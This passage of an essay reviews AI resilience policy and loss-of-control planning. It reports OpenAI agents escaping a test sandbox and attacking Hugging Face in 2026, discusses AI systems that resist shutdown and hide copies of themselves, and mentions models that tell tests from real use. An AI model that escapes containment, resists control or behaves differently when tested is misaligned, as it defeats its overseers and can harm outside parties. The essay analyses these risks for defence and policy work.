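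Nuclear regulators and public health bodies built this kind of coordination over decades of practice. Mengesha doubts that learning by doing will be possible, or desirable, with AI, because harms could become more severe while the time to respond gets shorter. Companies also have little reason to prepare, since they bear the cost while the benefits go to everyone.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) assume in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that powerful AI will spread. Controlling who has it gets harder as more developers become able to build it, and such controls also block beneficial uses. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. People can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. For cyberattacks on a hospital, this might mean deterring attackers through the law,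 fixing software vulnerabilities and restoring patient records from backups.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues use "resilience" in a similarly broad way. Their examples for biological attacks include screening orders for dangerous DNA sequences, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines. Screening is prevention if the loss event is the release of a pathogen, so supporting resilience does not always mean supporting mitigation.

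Current resilience efforts have been described as "uneven and largely untested", with little evidence on how well most measures work against AI-related harms. Some defensive tools, such as programs that find weaknesses in software, could also help attackers. Funding is small compared with spending on AI itself. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, so the total for resilience alone is hard to determine.

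### Making loss of control survivable

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which people could regain control at great cost from cases in which they could not regain it at all. He wants to spend money now on making the second kind recoverable. For example, engineers could install physical shutdown switches at power stations and fit autonomous machines with hardware that stops them from running without human authorisation. If these measures worked, money for emergency response in such cases would no longer be wasted.

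He recommends different responses to different causes. AI systems might interact too quickly for people to supervise, even if none of them resists human control. Automatic circuit breakers could interrupt these interactions, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. A system that resisted control would call for escalating steps, from isolating some computers to cutting off electricity. Responders would then have to find any hidden copies before restoring service, or the problem could start again.

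Cutting off electricity could itself kill many people. Gruetzemacher therefore also wants stronger food and medicine supplies, partly so that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown. Stronger supplies would also reduce the harm from a false alarm, but they might make false alarms more likely to lead to a shutdown.

He proposes his framework but doesn't test it. He argues that engineers can rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not break. Such limits may protect a switch or a code, but they do not stop someone from persuading the person in charge of it. He calls resilience "politically tractable", although hardening power stations and food supplies across a country would require money and cooperation from many organisations.

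### Whether there will be time to adapt

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main policy approach to catastrophic risk. They argue that drastic measures based on fears of superintelligence could make things worse. Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, criticises attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They consider this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

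They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Resilience requires better everyday policymaking, and politicians find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than on society at large. The commentator Stephen Downes summarises the main objection, which is that resilience requires action by a much wider set of people and organisations.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger if change is slow, because people then have more time to build defences. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and considers preparations for catastrophic risks incomplete but on track. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It still concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about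 policy, because defences must keep up if attackers' abilities are growing quickly.

### Christiano's model of technical and social solutions

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, on Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a way to compare technical and social measures. He suggests that safe AI systems may be less efficient than unsafe ones. Engineers can narrow this gap, and society can discourage people from using the unsafe systems. Success at one can partly make up for weakness at the other.

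In his model, a system's efficiency depends on how its cost compares with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task, so a system that costs twice as much has an efficiency of 50%. Safety is the share of a system's output that its user keeps. The rest goes towards goals the user does not endorse.

Suppose an unsafe system produces 100 units of output and the user keeps 70. A safe system with an efficiency of 50% produces 50 units for the same money, and the user keeps them all. Someone who cares only about their own returns will choose the unsafe system. If engineers raise the safe system's efficiency to 90%, that person will choose it instead. Others may still prefer the unsafe system because they share its goals or because someone pays them to use it.

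A large gap becomes more dangerous over time because users can reinvest what they gain. Suppose ordinary investments grow by 5% a year and unsafe AI investments by 50%. After ten years, a dollar in ordinary investments becomes about $1.63, while a dollar in unsafe AI becomes about $58, roughly 35 times as much. Unsafe investments that started as 0.1% of the total would make up more than half of it after 20 years. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage would multiply relative influence by a factor of 30 to 1,000 each decade, depending on which growth rate the advantage applies to.

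With a 10% advantage, the unsafe investments would grow by 5.5% a year instead of 5%, and after a decade would be only about 5% ahead of the others. Modest pressures might offset this, since some engineers would rather work on safe projects and regulators could make unsafe ones slightly more expensive. A tenfold advantage would probably require strict international controls, which countries and companies would have strong incentives to break. Christiano therefore thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% advantage but probably could not handle a tenfold one.

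This is why he places the most value on raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90%. He gives no probabilities for each level, but the following made-up figures fit his judgement:

| Efficiency of safe systems | Chance that society avoids disaster |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% |

Raising efficiency from 1% to 10% adds only 3 percentage points to the chance of avoiding disaster, because a tenfold gap remains. Raising it from 10% to 90% adds 75 points, and going from 90% to 100% adds another 20. Because 20 points is still a lot, Christiano's view that researchers need not focus on reaching 100% makes most sense if the last improvements are very difficult.

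### Testing the model's assumptions

Christiano's model describes unsafe systems gaining influence through economic growth, which gives society years to notice. It fits less well if one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe directly. A 10% advantage might then be too large, because even a few reckless users could cause a catastrophe. Christiano warns against relying on conclusions that are very sensitive to the model.

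The model also works best when people can tell which systems are unsafe. If a dangerous system appears safe, people may choose it even when a safe one is just as efficient. Tests and inspections would then matter more than closing the efficiency gap.

Growth may also be slower than the example suggests. Unsafe AI might do office work at a tenth of the cost, but its owner would still need electricity, land and permission to build. These limits would reduce the advantage of a tenfold cost gap, though perhaps not enough to make the gap safe.

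Social measures can change the gap as well as help people resist the incentive it creates. In the example with 70 and 50 units, a fine that cost more than 20 units on average would make the safe system more profitable. Workers' compensation gave factory owners a similar reason to install guards. Developers could estimate the gap by comparing the cost and performance of the same AI with and without its safeguards.

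Very fast progress would change Christiano's conclusion. If AI went from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days or weeks, its first developer might take control before rivals caught up. A safe system that was 10% as efficient might still succeed, taking ten weeks instead of one. Reaching 10% efficiency would then matter more, but Christiano considers such fast progress unlikely.

### Technical work without institutions

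The AI researcher Stephen Casper thinks AI safety researchers concentrate too much on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. He argues that alignment is enough only if the operators are reliably responsible and AI's wider effects on society don't cause a disaster. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where engineers can make weapons and power stations that generally work as intended, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions.

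Casper adds that better alignment can speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful, since an obedient system also obeys a malicious user. He would prioritize government expertise, transparency and preparation for disasters.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that both kinds of work are necessary. He gave the example of laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Some do so without adequate precautions, but inventing high-security laboratories was still worthwhile. Some people need to develop the precautions while others make sure that laboratories use them. Casper agreed that such precautions are valuable, but said that current alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough.

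They therefore disagree mainly about how difficult it will be to align future systems. The nuclear comparison shows that technology can be dangerous even when it does what its users intend, but a bomb does not make plans of its own. If future AI does, better institutions will not be enough without technical methods that work on it.

Recent incidents support part of Casper's argument. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), finds that developers could have prevented many of these incidents with existing methods. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability, and adds societal resilience as a fourth main area of research because of gaps in prevention.

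### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well its models could attack computers and had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. OpenAI attributes the attack to the models' attempts to solve the test.

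| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use an internal OpenAI system in unexpected ways to exchange messages |
| Early July | Agents compromise that system and cause an outage |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and plans |

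The test environment failed to isolate OpenAI's models, but the company's security team noticed unusual behaviour, and Hugging Face separately detected and contained the attack before it did major damage, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Says Advanced AI Models Escaped Test Environment In Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

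Better prevention might also have worked. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, a security specialist argues that OpenAI should have run the test on computers not connected to the internet. Another expert suggests the company was "maybe a little sloppy". OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

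OpenAI first tightened its infrastructure controls, monitoring and safeguards for tests, while Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected systems. The August plan includes tighter network access, regular security testing, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that agents had no safe way to exit. The company concluded that its controls for prevention, detection and mitigation need to be independent of one another. The list of changes does not show how well they work, but outside testers could check this by trying to defeat them.

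Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test* reports that Congressman Greg Casar responded to the incident by calling for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. Mandatory disclosure would help other developers learn from such failures without repeating them.

Crawford's supporters can point out that this failure was recoverable and led to improvements. His critics can answer that agents had already behaved unexpectedly in May and early July, yet the attack still happened. Both points are fair, but one recoverable incident cannot show whether more serious failures will also come with warnings or leave time to respond.

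### What would settle the factual disagreements

Much of the dispute about speed concerns whether defences can spread as quickly as dangerous capabilities. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models on common tests. Researchers could compare that delay with the time hospitals, banks and power companies take to fix newly discovered weaknesses. If the fixes regularly take longer, relying on adaptation alone will be risky. Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to make predictions that both sides can check to see whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

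People can test some of the steps that would have to come before human extinction, though not extinction itself. Companies could practise shutting down a data centre and restoring its services from backups. A test team could hide copies of a harmless program across a network and see whether responders find them all. Failing such a test would show that a recovery plan is inadequate, but passing would be weaker evidence that the plan works, because a highly capable AI might hide copies better than the test team did.

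AI disasters will come with warnings only if dangerous behaviour appears first in weaker systems. After each serious failure, investigators could check whether earlier models had behaved similarly and whether anyone had noticed. If they often find no earlier signs, relying on near misses for warning will look much less safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring for a model than for a smoke alarm.

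Uncertainty about these facts can make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate negotiations, in which participants could avoid a shared catastrophe by contributing enough money. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes.

Better evidence would not settle every disagreement. Two people could agree that unrestricted AI development has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, and that licensing every developer would halve that chance, and still disagree about whether to require licences. One may give more weight to future lives, and the other to the freedom of developers who have harmed nobody.
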